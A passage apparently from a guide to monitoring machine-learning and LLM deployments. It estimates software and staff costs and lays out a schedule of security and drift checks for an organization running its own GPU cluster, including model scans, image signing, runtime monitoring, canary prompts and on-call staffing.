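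The software can cost little. Wyse's *Evidently AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives*, a third-party listing from April 2026, lists a free plan for the hosted Evidently service with 10,000 rows a month and another with 100,000 rows for $80 a month. This team produces about 75,000 rows a month, so the $80 plan would be enough. Hourly border-input checks cost about $2 a year in the study by Chauvin and colleagues. The canaries add 6,000 requests a month to the provider's bill.

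Staff time probably costs more. If someone spends 15 minutes on the reports each working day and grades 50 answers a week at two minutes each, routine monitoring takes about 12 hours a month. Setting up the tools and investigating alerts would add to that.

### A set for an organization with its own GPU cluster

An organization that hosts its own models needs the same data checks and canaries. It also has to protect the weights, the machines and the boundaries between teams.

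| When | What runs | Possible tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before an outside model enters | File scan on an isolated machine | ModelScan |
| At every deployment | Check of image signatures, approved digests and model files | Cosign with an admission controller, OpenSSF model-signing |
| Continuously | Watch on processes, files and connections | Falco or Tetragon |
| Continuously | Copying of audit logs to a separate account, with combined alerts | A log-analysis system |
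| Daily | Summaries of large datasets and drift tests | TensorFlow Data Validation or whylogs, with Evidently |
| Daily | Canary prompts and graded answers for each LLM application | Self-hosted Langfuse, Phoenix, MLflow or Opik |
| Daily | Comparison of running images and weights with the approved list | A scheduled script |
| Quarterly | Access audit, isolation tests and a drill | Staff from another team |

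Falco and Tetragon observe much the same activity, so the organization should start with one of them. It can run new rules for two weeks without paging anyone, remove the common false alerts, and then turn on paging for the rest.

Responding to alerts at any hour takes more people than installing the tools. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call rota is cheaper because engineers work at night only when an alert fires. Handling 30 alerts a day would take two and a half hours at the pace in Erbacher's example, 12 alerts an hour. The sample of 150 jobs described earlier would add 50 hours each quarter.
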